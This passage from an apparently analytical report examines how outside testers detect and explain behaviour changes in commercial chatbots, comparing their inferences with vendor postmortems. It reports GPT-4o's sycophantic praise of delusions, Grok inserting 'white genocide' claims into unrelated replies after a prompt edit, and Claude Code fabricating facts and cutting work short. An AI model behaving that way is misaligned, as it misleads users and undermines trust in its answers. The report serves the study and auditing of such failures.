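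Facchini calls drift "an interpretation rather than [...] an identified cause". The 2025 program did not store the served-model string, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back that far, so the only record of which model Facchini requested is the program itself. Even with a complete record, the answers would not show whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or replaced the model behind the name. Facchini therefore claims only that the output returned under the identifier changed. The 2025 data also come from a single run, so nobody knows how much GPT-4.1 varied from week to week at that time.

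### A direction that lasted and sizes that did not

The elite premium was consistent. Facchini measured it in 16 runs of models from five vendors using the original pitch, and every run gave a positive premium with an interval that excluded zero. In October 2026, six models also judged five other pitches, for products ranging from bookkeeping software to a physiotherapy app. The premium passed the strict test in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The direction of the effect therefore doesn't depend on one vendor or one pitch. But every prompt used one of the same six universities, so the premium may be partly specific to Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua.

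The premium's effect size (d), which is the gap in euros divided by the standard deviation, ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. A change in d can reflect a change in the gap, the spread of the amounts, or both. Between Mistral's older model and its successor, the gap shrank from 24,084 to 19,691 euros, but d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the standard deviation fell from 106,000 to 39,000 euros.

Between DeepSeek's older model and its successor, the premium shifted from how much money founders received towards whether they received any. Among founders who received money, the gap fell from 30,435 euros to 9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who received any grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have missed that increase and reported a large improvement.

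Some results changed within five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 in September to 0.88 in October, although the model name and served-model string stayed the same. This change passed the strict test. In October, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other twenty took 18, so server conditions may have differed during the run. Facchini ran the model only twice and cannot say whether the change was lasting or ordinary variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved over the same period, from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so Facchini attributes the change to an unstable model.

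The hypotheses about GPT-4.1 came after the first two waves, so that result was not a prediction. Facchini also used Claude to draft much of the paper and write analysis scripts. The raw responses are in a repository, so other researchers can recalculate the figures.

### The same statement by API and web

Facchini used only APIs, but most people use a website or an app. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, sent the same prompts both ways in four periods between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement, based on the ideas of the ethnonationalist writer Frank Salter, moved from accepted ideas about altruism among relatives to the claim, rejected by mainstream biologists, that migration erodes an evolutionary benefit of ethnic unity.

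Two control statements went through the same procedure. One was a textbook account of natural selection, and the other claimed that parents who build muscle by exercise have stronger children. Every model gave the first an average rating of 95 to 100 and the second 0 to 5, by both routes and in all four periods. So when a model's rating of the ethnonationalist statement changed, it was still using the scale correctly and rating basic biology accurately.

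These are some of the average ratings of that statement in February 2026:

| Model | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

The fifteen web runs of Grok 4.1 Fast had an average rating of 5.5, but no web user would have seen that rating, because thirteen runs returned 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42. Three months earlier, the two routes had similar averages, 74.8 and 71.7.

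Temperature can't explain the gap between the API and the website, so something else must have differed, such as the system prompt, a filter, the tools or the model itself. The API tests used a temperature of zero, while website users cannot set the temperature. However, temperature doesn't affect which token is most likely, and at temperature zero the API's ratings all began with a 7 or an 8. If the website ran the same model with the same input at a higher temperature, an answer beginning with 0 would therefore have at most an even chance, and the probability of 13 or more zeros in 15 runs would be below 0.4%.

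Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, noting that Grok gave no reasons and that in one run it wrote 40 and then added 0. But the prompt had asked for a number without explanation, and 0 is a defensible rating for a claim that specialists reject. The website also gave the natural selection statement a high rating, so it was not answering 0 to everything. An instruction or filter aimed at this subject would fit the results at least as well.

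The cause of an earlier change in Grok 4's web ratings is easier to locate. Around the end of October 2025, the ratings ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2. About a week later, they ranged from 70 to 75, with an average of 71.0. The API average was 24.8 both times. A mistake in the prompt or a change to a model shared by the website and the API should have affected the API ratings too, so the cause was probably specific to the website.

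Elon Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts on November 7, just before the second set of measurements, but xAI published no documentation of it. Scarso and colleagues call the change a silent patch. Either a new system prompt or routing to a different model would explain it. When they tested Grok 4 Fast through the API later that month, it rated the statement 70 in all 20 runs. If xAI had begun sending web users to that model, the ratings would have looked much the same.

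### Did the refusals disappear?

Two models sometimes declined to rate the ethnonationalist statement, which Scarso and colleagues consider the most defensible response. They conclude that this behaviour eroded in each model's next version, but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests.

GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused in none of its 20 runs on the same dates in February. If both models had the same refusal rate, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 0 would be about 0.23 (two-sided Fisher's exact test), so the February runs do not establish that the newer model refuses less often.

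The November wave strengthens the case. Comparing 6 of 20 with 0 of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.02, and combining both waves of GPT-5.1 Chat (9 of 40) gives a similar figure. But these calculations compare different dates as well as different versions. The researchers also requested the model as gpt-5.1-chat-latest, which looks like an alias, so the November and February answers may come from different snapshots. All of these runs repeat one prompt, so a decline would apply to that statement and perhaps not to pseudo-science in general.

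The numbers for Claude are much clearer, but the comparison is less direct. In November, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 web runs but rated the statement 25 in every API run. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 gave it a rating on the website. The researchers tested the intermediate version, Claude Opus 4.5, only through the API, where Opus 4.1 had not refused either. They did not retest Opus 4.1 on the website in February, so the refusals may have ended because Anthropic changed the model or because it changed the website's instructions for all its models.

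### A collapse in GPT-4o's results

Small repeated studies can produce dramatic changes that have little to do with the model. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o as a judge. A program chose among eleven ways of prompting another model, GPT-4o compared the answers, and the program gave more weight to the strategies that won. Liu wanted to know whether practice on one kind of task, A, affected the strategies the program later preferred on another kind, B. The measure was

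$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{A \to B} - w_B \rVert}{\lVert w_B \rVert}$$

where $w_B$ is the list of weights after practice on B alone and $w_{A \to B}$ is the list after practice on A and then B. A value of zero means that the earlier practice made no difference.

Eight repetitions in May 2026 averaged 1.176 and ranged from 0.738 to 1.741. Eight more in June, with the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o, all gave exactly zero. Liu considers a silent update the only plausible explanation.

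Exact zeros in eight comparisons could also mean that the weights never moved, for example because the program could not read the judge's replies. The program picked its strategies partly at random, so two rounds of practice should end with slightly different weights even if the judge had no preferences. In a separate test, Liu excluded a GPT-4o result as a data artefact because both the concentration of the weights and the accuracy were zero.

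Both waves also reached GPT-4o through api2d, a proxy service that could have changed what it returned without any action by OpenAI. On June 27, Liu requested the snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect reappeared, with averages of 1.254 and 1.007 for two versions of the procedure. The paper describes this result in one passage as confirmation from OpenAI's official API, but says in another that nobody attempted an official replication. A temporary fault at api2d or in Liu's program seems at least as likely as an update that OpenAI made and then reversed within weeks.

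### Testing consumer health chatbots

Differences between users are even harder to study than differences between dates. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried to find out whether chatbots give different health advice to different people. They invented users with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about subjects such as vaccination into conversations. They were also looking for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user instead of correcting them. Their paper reports five barriers they met and no data on the chatbots' responses:

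- Plain factual questions tended to get stable answers, while sycophancy may appear only after a user has pushed back several times.
- The websites did not disclose whether location, cookies, memory or subscription affected the answers, and testers could not always reset a session to a clean state.
- Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing.
- Scoring for accuracy missed tone and omissions, and a language model used as a judge may itself prefer agreeable answers.
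- The services changed without version identifiers that would let another team repeat the test.

The second barrier affects any claim about personalisation. If a new account and a two-year-old account get different advice about chest pain, the difference may come from stored memory, a regional filter or ordinary randomness. A tester can measure the randomness by giving the same conversation to several accounts with matching histories. If accounts with different histories differ no more than the matching ones do, there is no evidence of personalisation. If they differ more, the tester still needs to vary one feature at a time to find the cause, and may not be able to see some of the relevant features.

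Gorijavolu and colleagues conclude that no reliable independent framework exists for evaluating these chatbots in ordinary use. Their experience is good evidence that large studies of personalised services are difficult. Scarso and colleagues completed a smaller study by typing prompts into websites by hand. However, they started each run in a new chat so that earlier conversations would not affect the answers, and those conversations are part of what Gorijavolu and colleagues wanted to study.

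### Comparing a model with other models

Many sensitive questions have no agreed correct answer to compare a response with. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose comparative auditing, which measures how much one model's answers differ from those of other vendors' models. They want to detect proprietary alignment, their term for behaviour that a vendor has shaped to suit its own aims.

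Their first method uses an embedding model, a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. For N questions and K models, the deviation of model j is its average distance from all the others:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \text{dist}\left(e_i^{(j)}, e_i^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $e_i^{(j)}$ is the embedding of model j's answer to question i. A statistical test then checks whether the target model deviates more than the others.

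In the second method, a language model rates each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. For each question, the auditor subtracts the median score of the comparison models from the target's score. If the target scores 6 and the median of the others is 2, the deviation is 4. The overall result is the median of these deviations across all questions.

Repeated measurements can test scattered complaints systematically. Journalists had reported that DeepSeek-R1 avoided questions sensitive to the Chinese government. Arbabi and Kerschbaum wrote 100 questions in ten categories with the help of GPT-4o and collected 800 answers from eight deployments, including DeepSeek-R1 on both DeepSeek's own service and Amazon's Bedrock. Comparing those two is especially useful for locating the cause. If only DeepSeek's service avoids the questions, the cause is probably how DeepSeek runs the model,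 but if both do, the cause is more likely to be in the weights.

A deviation still doesn't establish that a vendor has a policy, because a model may differ from the others if its developer trained it on different texts, or if it writes shorter answers or handles a language badly. The result also depends on which models the auditor chooses for comparison. Arbabi and Kerschbaum state that they measure relative deviation and do not determine whether a vendor intended it. But they also call a model "proprietary aligned", in a relative sense, when it deviates systematically, and a reader who sees only that label could easily read it as a finding about the vendor's motives.

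The comparison can also flag the wrong model. Suppose seven of eight vendors block a question and one answers it. If the seven refusals are 0.1 apart from each other and the answer is 0.6 from each of them, the model that answers has a deviation of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.17. The embedding method would flag the only model without the restriction. The judge would not flag that model, but it would give the seven refusals a deviation of zero.

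Facchini's elite premium is a real example of shared behaviour, since every model favoured founders from elite universities. Comparing the models with one another could therefore show only which ones favoured them more strongly. To find the premium itself, Facchini had to change the university in the prompt and keep everything else the same.

### What each comparison rules out

A finding becomes more convincing when it reappears under different conditions, but each repetition deals with particular rival explanations:

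| The finding reappears | Explanation this makes unlikely | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| In many runs on the same day | A chance answer | A temporary fault |
| On a later date | A temporary fault or a short trial by the vendor | A lasting quirk of the prompt or account |
| On another surface | A system prompt or filter used on only one surface | A rule that applies to both |
| On unrelated accounts | One user's memory, settings or history | A rule for all new accounts |
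| In another team's test | A mistake in one team's program or scoring | A flaw in prompts that both teams used |
| In other vendors' models | A rule specific to one vendor | Similar training data or a leading prompt |

Disagreement between measurements can be just as informative if the tester changes one condition at a time. Grok's web ratings more than doubled while its API ratings stayed the same, which points to the website as the source of the change more strongly than the web ratings alone could. One API measurement and one website measurement taken a month apart would not have shown whether a difference came from the date or from how the tester accessed Grok.

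The studies of closed models also lacked a fixed reference. A tester could run an open-weight model on their own computer in every wave, with the same prompts and scoring program. If its results stay the same while the commercial service's results change, a mistake in the tester's procedure becomes much less likely. In Liu's study, using a local model as the judge in June would have shown whether the procedure was still working.

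Comparisons between accounts remain the least developed. Scarso and colleagues used two accounts for each model but published only the combined results, so readers cannot tell whether the accounts agreed. Even if they did, ordinary customers' accounts might not, because both test accounts belonged to the same research team and were probably more alike than those of two ordinary customers.

A second team contributes most when it varies the test as well as repeating it. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced GPT-4's terse answers from June 2023, so a mistake in the original program was an unlikely explanation. But they needed a new set of numbers to show that the apparent loss of mathematical ability depended on testing only primes. Another team can still repeat Facchini's test of GPT-4.1 with different founder names until January 14, 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut the snapshot down.

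## Cases in which the vendor later gave the cause

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed. In a few other cases, the vendor later named a cause for what outsiders had noticed, so readers can compare the outsiders' inferences with the vendor's account. That account is better evidence than a guess from outputs, because the vendor can read its own logs and undo its own changes. But outsiders can rarely check it, and the vendor has an interest in how the account makes it look.

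The best-documented case concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It lets a Claude model read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, sometimes for half an hour without supervision.

### The complaints about Claude Code

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that developers found Claude had begun to ignore instructions, take poor shortcuts and make more mistakes on complex work. The most detailed evidence came with a complaint that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed on GitHub in early April. According to Agent Hypervisor's blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik analyzed the data.

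That analysis, by benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session files from four software projects. They contain 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions by the model such as reading a file or running a command. The main measure is how many files the model read for each edit it made:

| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
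|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

A programmer who changes a file without reading it is likely to break something, so these numbers fit the complaints well. benvanik blamed a reduction in the model's reasoning. Claude Code used to display this reasoning, but Anthropic gradually hid it from this team's logs between March 5 and March 12. Someone independently reported the drop in quality on March 8, the day the hidden share passed half. benvanik concluded that Anthropic had cut the reasoning and then hidden it so that customers would not notice.

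To estimate the length of hidden reasoning, benvanik used the signature, a string that accompanies each block of reasoning whether or not the text is visible. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median length was about 2,200 characters until February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 after March 12, when all reasoning was hidden.

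These estimates are evidence against the idea that hiding the reasoning shortened it. Nearly all of the drop in length came before Anthropic hid any reasoning, and the reasoning blocks were slightly longer afterward.

### What the logs can support

The team changed how it worked during the same weeks. In February it ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In March it ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and 26% of its requests came from subagents, which are additional copies of the model that the main one starts for a subtask. A change in the mix of work can lower the average even if the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose that supervised sessions have 6.6 reads per edit and automated ones have 1. If automated sessions come to make 80% of the edits, the overall figure falls to

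$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 6.6 \approx 2.1$$

which is close to the measured 2.0. The published tables don't separate the sessions in this way, so readers can't tell how much of the fall has this explanation.

benvanik counted 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold rise. The report attributes a factor of five to ten to the larger number of sessions and most of the rest, a factor of 8 to 16, to failed attempts and corrections. But it also counts 5,608 user prompts in February, and each prompt should cause at least one request. Some February requests are therefore probably missing from the count. With at least 5,608 requests in February, the rise was at most 21-fold, which leaves a factor of only about two to four for wasted work.

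The baseline is also weak. Most of the January logs no longer exist because Claude Code deletes old logs by default. In the surviving logs, the model made 21.8 reads per edit in the week of January 26 and 6.3 the following week, a drop of more than two thirds within the period that the report treats as good.

The report describes a small program that blocked the model from stopping when it used phrases such as "good stopping point". The program intervened 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the team added each phrase after a particular incident, and seems to have written the program only when the problem appeared. If so, its log would have no entries for earlier weeks, however the model had behaved.

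The report also argues that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to server load. Before the reasoning was hidden, the hourly median signature varied by a factor of 2.6 over the day, and afterward by a factor of 8.8. The highest later median comes from an hour with 13 blocks and the next highest from an hour with 50. Without those two hours, the later factor is also 2.6.

Claude wrote the report, and in a closing note it asks for its ability to think to be restored. A user convinced that the model had become careless therefore relied on it to analyse the evidence. The counts may still be right, but they all come from one team, and an independent recount would be more useful than the report's confident prose. Even so, the logs are much better evidence than a complaint from memory, because they contain dates and actions that other people can dispute.

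### Anthropic's first reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on April 6 on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not the reasoning itself. The setting, which users could turn off, saved the time needed to summarize the reasoning. His reply implies that the visible text had always been a summary, in which case benvanik's proxy measured the length of summaries.

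Cherny also named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model vary how long it reasons at each step, when it launched Claude Opus 4.6 on February 9. It then lowered the default effort setting from high to medium on March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account). Cherny was responding to a claim that reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February. The March change came too late to explain that drop, but adaptive thinking and the new model both came before it.

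Anthropic had announced the lower default in a dialog inside the product and, according to the company, in its changelog. Some users still missed it. One wrote in the Hacker News thread that he learned of the change only after the output had got much worse, and that he lost about a day of work as a result.

The report's author replied that the problem had persisted with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off, but the report contains no comparison of results under different settings to support this. Cherny asked other users for session IDs, and one supplied five transcripts.

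In his next comment, bcherny wrote that Anthropic's records showed high effort on every request in those sessions, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while its answers were correct on the turns with long reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking had allowed too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. The user did so and reported equally poor results, but another user reported a large improvement.

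Five transcripts selected by a dissatisfied user cannot show how common the problem was. But Cherny had records of how much reasoning each turn had received. Without them, the user could see only that some answers were false, and an outsider would probably have kept blaming the effort setting.

### The postmortem of April 23

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

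| In effect | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Medium instead of high default effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 to 20 | An instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers cache recent requests, which makes repeating them cheaper, but they discard the cached copy after a period of inactivity. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A programming error repeated the deletion on every later turn of that session. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and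 users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The instruction to write less was in the system prompt and limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without noticing any harm. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation) and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

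An ablation is good evidence of a cause because the vendor changes one thing and keeps everything else fixed. An outsider could not have run one, and would also have struggled to measure the effect. If the drop was three percentage points on a test where the model normally solves 80% of the tasks, the formula for comparing two waves requires about 2,900 independent tasks per wave, and one of those waves would have had to fall within the four days that the instruction was in effect.

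Anthropic writes that neither its own tests nor its everyday use reproduced any of the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug even from staff who tested the public version, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A vendor's statement that it can't reproduce a problem is therefore weak evidence that users are mistaken. Anthropic says users made the diagnosis possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

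### Which outside claims held up

The symptoms in the GitHub analysis align closely with the three causes, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes, but the dates do not. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, and reached 1.6 in the week of March 30. About three quarters of the decline therefore happened more than two weeks before the earliest of the three changes. The logs end on April 1, so they cover less than a week of the deletion bug and none of the period of shorter answers.

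The lower default effort may have contributed to the later part of the decline, though the report's author claimed to have used maximum effort. Adaptive thinking, the new model and the team's changing workload are all possible causes of the February part. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, although Cherny had written that he was investigating it with the model team.

| Outside claim | Anthropic's account | Result |
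|---|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse for some users | Three changes harmed it | Supported |
| The tool reasoned less by default | Anthropic lowered the default effort | Supported from March 4 |
| The model forgot what it was doing | A bug deleted its reasoning | Supported from March 26 |
| Usage limits ran out too fast | The same bug probably caused this | Supported, with less certainty |
| Hiding the reasoning reduced it | The setting affected only the display | Contradicted, also by the report's own estimates |
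| The model was worse through the API too | The API was unaffected | Contradicted by Anthropic alone |
| Quality fell from mid-February | No explanation in the postmortem | Unresolved |
| Anthropic cut reasoning to save computing power | Denied | Unresolved |

The claim about the API matters because, if true, it would mean that the product got worse but the model did not. Willison (2026), in a blog post the day after the postmortem, accepted that the models were not to blame and blamed the harness, the software around the model. Some users had reported otherwise, including a Hacker News commenter who described the same decline while using Claude through a different coding tool that had hardly changed since December. That is an anecdote without numbers, but Anthropic published no API measurements either. Someone who had sent the same coding tasks to the API every week since January could have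 tested the claim.

The dispute about computing power is over Anthropic's intent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that Anthropic denied the changes had anything to do with limited capacity or with Mythos, its larger new model. Anthropic said it lowered the effort because of long delays and users' complaints about token use. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, also quotes the company as saying that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort would save computing power whatever the motive, so we can't tell from the outputs or the dates whether Anthropic lowered it for that reason.

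Axios also mentions habituation, the idea that users notice more flaws as they get used to a tool. This may explain some of the complaints, but not a deletion bug. Other figures that circulated at the time add little. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. These results show that the code was often insecure, but they are hardly evidence that it had become less secure. The head of another security company, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article does not explain how the team combined defects, security issues and completed tasks into one figure.

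The postmortem also left later complaints unanswered. InfoQ describes users who found Claude Code handing tasks to Haiku, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs. Another user claimed that the instruction to write less was still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. That user built a workaround and got better results, which InfoQ treats as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround targeted five different faults, so the improvement does not show that the instruction caused any of them.

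### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how ChatGPT praised almost any idea users proposed and, in some reports, supported delusions and destructive plans. Users concluded that the update had made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI agreed within days.

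In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated responses more likely in future. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

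Outsiders could not have found this cause by questioning ChatGPT, because a new system prompt can also make a model flatter its users. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Because the two changes came so close together, anyone who compared the old and new prompts and saw the flattery decline might easily have taken the old prompt for the original cause. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote about the new prompt before he learned from OpenAI's account that it was a temporary fix.

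OpenAI knew what it had changed, but its explanation of why the behaviour emerged is a hypothesis. The company calls it an early assessment and writes that each of several changes "may have played a part". It published no experiment in which it removed the new reward signal and left the other changes in place. The explanation is less well supported than Anthropic's claim about the 25-word limit.

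OpenAI's internal tests also missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later acknowledged that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes had too little detail. A tester who relied on those notes would have known that something had changed, but not what to test for.

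### Grok's altered prompt

For several hours on May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X, whatever users had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which the question was about a baseball player's statistics.

The pattern pointed to an instruction that applied to every request. A model that had only learned a biased view of South Africa would not be expected to mention the country in an answer about baseball. The short duration also fit a change to the system prompt, which a company can make and reverse within minutes. But a faulty search tool that supplied the same material with every question could have produced similar replies, so the pattern alone did not establish the cause.

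*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that when users asked Grok why it brought up white genocide, it answered that its system prompt told it to accept the claims as real and to reflect them even in unrelated answers. The article warns that Grok is not a reliable source about itself.

The next day, xAI confirmed that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This matches Grok's answer about which part of the system was responsible, but xAI did not publish the altered text, so nobody outside the company can confirm the wording Grok gave. The company also did not identify the person or explain how the change had bypassed its review.

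Users had correctly suspected that the prompt was the cause. That does not settle whether xAI's management knew of the change, and only the company's word supports its claim that the change was unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored some sources. xAI may have given the same explanation twice because its controls were poor or because the explanation was convenient.

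In response, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can read the published prompts but can't verify that the running service uses them. Scarso and colleagues found no documentation of Grok's prompt update that November.

### ChatGPT sends sensitive messages elsewhere

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that another model sometimes answered when a conversation became emotional. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, reports that an investigation posted on X on September 27 relied on telemetry, the technical data that an app exchanges with its servers. The telemetry included the name of a model that OpenAI had not documented, gpt-5-chat-safety. The users inferred that OpenAI was redirecting their messages without telling them.

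OpenAI confirmed the redirection the next day. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the company had begun testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such cases. The system routed each message separately, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

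The word "undisclosed" in lex-au's title is only partly right, because OpenAI had announced some routing in advance, but not how broadly it would apply it. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The Decoder points out that the announcement presented this as a safeguard for "acute distress", whereas Turley's statement covered sensitive and emotional topics in general.

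Here outsiders identified the mechanism before the vendor explained it, because they had telemetry as well as the text of the answers. The text alone could not have ruled out new instructions to the same model as the cause of the change in tone. The name gpt-5-chat-safety in the telemetry is OpenAI's own label, like a served-model string, and does not show which weights ran. Turley's statement did not give the share of messages affected or the rule that triggers a switch, so a user whose harmless message went to the other model could not tell whether this was a mistake or intended.

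### Why explained cases are not a fair sample

Outsiders were right about the change in behaviour in all four cases, but this does not show that such claims are usually right. Vendors decide which claims to explain, and they are more likely to publish an account when the problem is real, widely noticed and already fixed. They have little reason to write a postmortem about a complaint that turned out to be a chance run of bad answers.

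Suppose that users make 100 claims that a service has changed, and 30 of them are correct. If the vendor explains 12 of the correct claims and one of the 70 mistaken ones, 12 of the 13 explained claims are correct. Anyone who studied only the explained claims would put the users' accuracy at 92% instead of 30%. They could also underestimate it, for instance if the vendor published many rebuttals and stayed quiet about its faults.

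Users also often complain about declining quality when nothing has changed. Anthropic writes that it initially had trouble distinguishing the Claude Code reports from normal variation in user feedback. If some users complain every week, some will complain just before any real change and will later appear to have detected it.

The published causes are probably also unrepresentative. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI described errors of judgment, a programming bug, an unauthorised edit and a safety measure. None described a decision to give customers worse service to save money. Such decisions may be rare, but a vendor that made one would have good reason not to explain it, so their absence from these four cases is little evidence either way.

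A fairer sample would include every finding by outside researchers, recorded before anyone knows which ones the vendor will confirm. Chauvin and colleagues came close to this in their daily checks of commercial endpoints. They found eight lasting changes, one of which was confirmed by a changelog. The other seven may also have been real, but without an answer from the vendors they are not evidence for or against the method.

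## How to report an observation

Most testers will never get an explanation from the vendor, so they should describe a finding in words that stay true whatever the cause. How much they can say depends on what they recorded during the test. Facchini, for example, could compare the 2025 and 2026 prompts for GPT-4.1 because the 2025 program had saved its prompts, but could not compare the served-model strings, which the program had not saved.

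### The minimum record

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date, time and time zone of every request | Others can compare the results with changelogs and outages |
| Surface, including any reseller or proxy | Each may add its own instructions and filters |
| Account type, age and region; memory and custom instructions | Vendors can treat accounts differently |
| Identifier requested and served-model string returned | An alias may have moved, or a fallback model may have answered |
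| Settings sent, and settings left at their defaults | Vendors can change a default |
| Full prompts, including any system prompt and earlier turns | Small changes in wording or context can change the answer |
| Number of runs per prompt, and their order | Readers can judge the uncertainty and spot a change partway through |
| Refusals, errors and retries | Leaving them out can change the result |
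| Raw outputs and request IDs | Others can score the answers again, and the vendor can find them in its logs |

Resellers are easy to overlook. Scarso and colleagues first sent their API requests through the reseller OpenRouter, but stopped using it after the ratings they got differed by up to 10 points from those they got through the vendors' own APIs. A report that gave only the model's name would have hidden that difference.

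Reports also need to give the settings used for each model, because it is often impossible to use the same settings for all of them. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 where the vendor allowed it, but Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept a temperature setting, and users can't turn off reasoning in Gemini 3.7 Flash.

A tester using a website may see only a model's label. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examines 2,400 answers to questions about US elections and names the default consumer model of each of six developers, such as GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. These names are more specific than "ChatGPT" or "Claude", but readers also need to know when the answers were collected.

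Testers will not be able to fill in some fields. Gorijavolu and colleagues, for instance, could not find out which facts about a user shaped a health chatbot's answers. Testers should write "not disclosed" in these fields, because a blank could also mean that they forgot to check.

Refusals and errors cause the most trouble when the tester calculates a rate. Suppose that 100 requests produce 70 answers, 12 refusals and 18 time-outs. The refusal rate is 12% of all requests, or 14.6% of those that got a response. If a filter caused the time-outs by cutting the connection, the refusal rate could be as high as 30%. Publishing all three counts lets readers see how much the rate depends on the time-outs.

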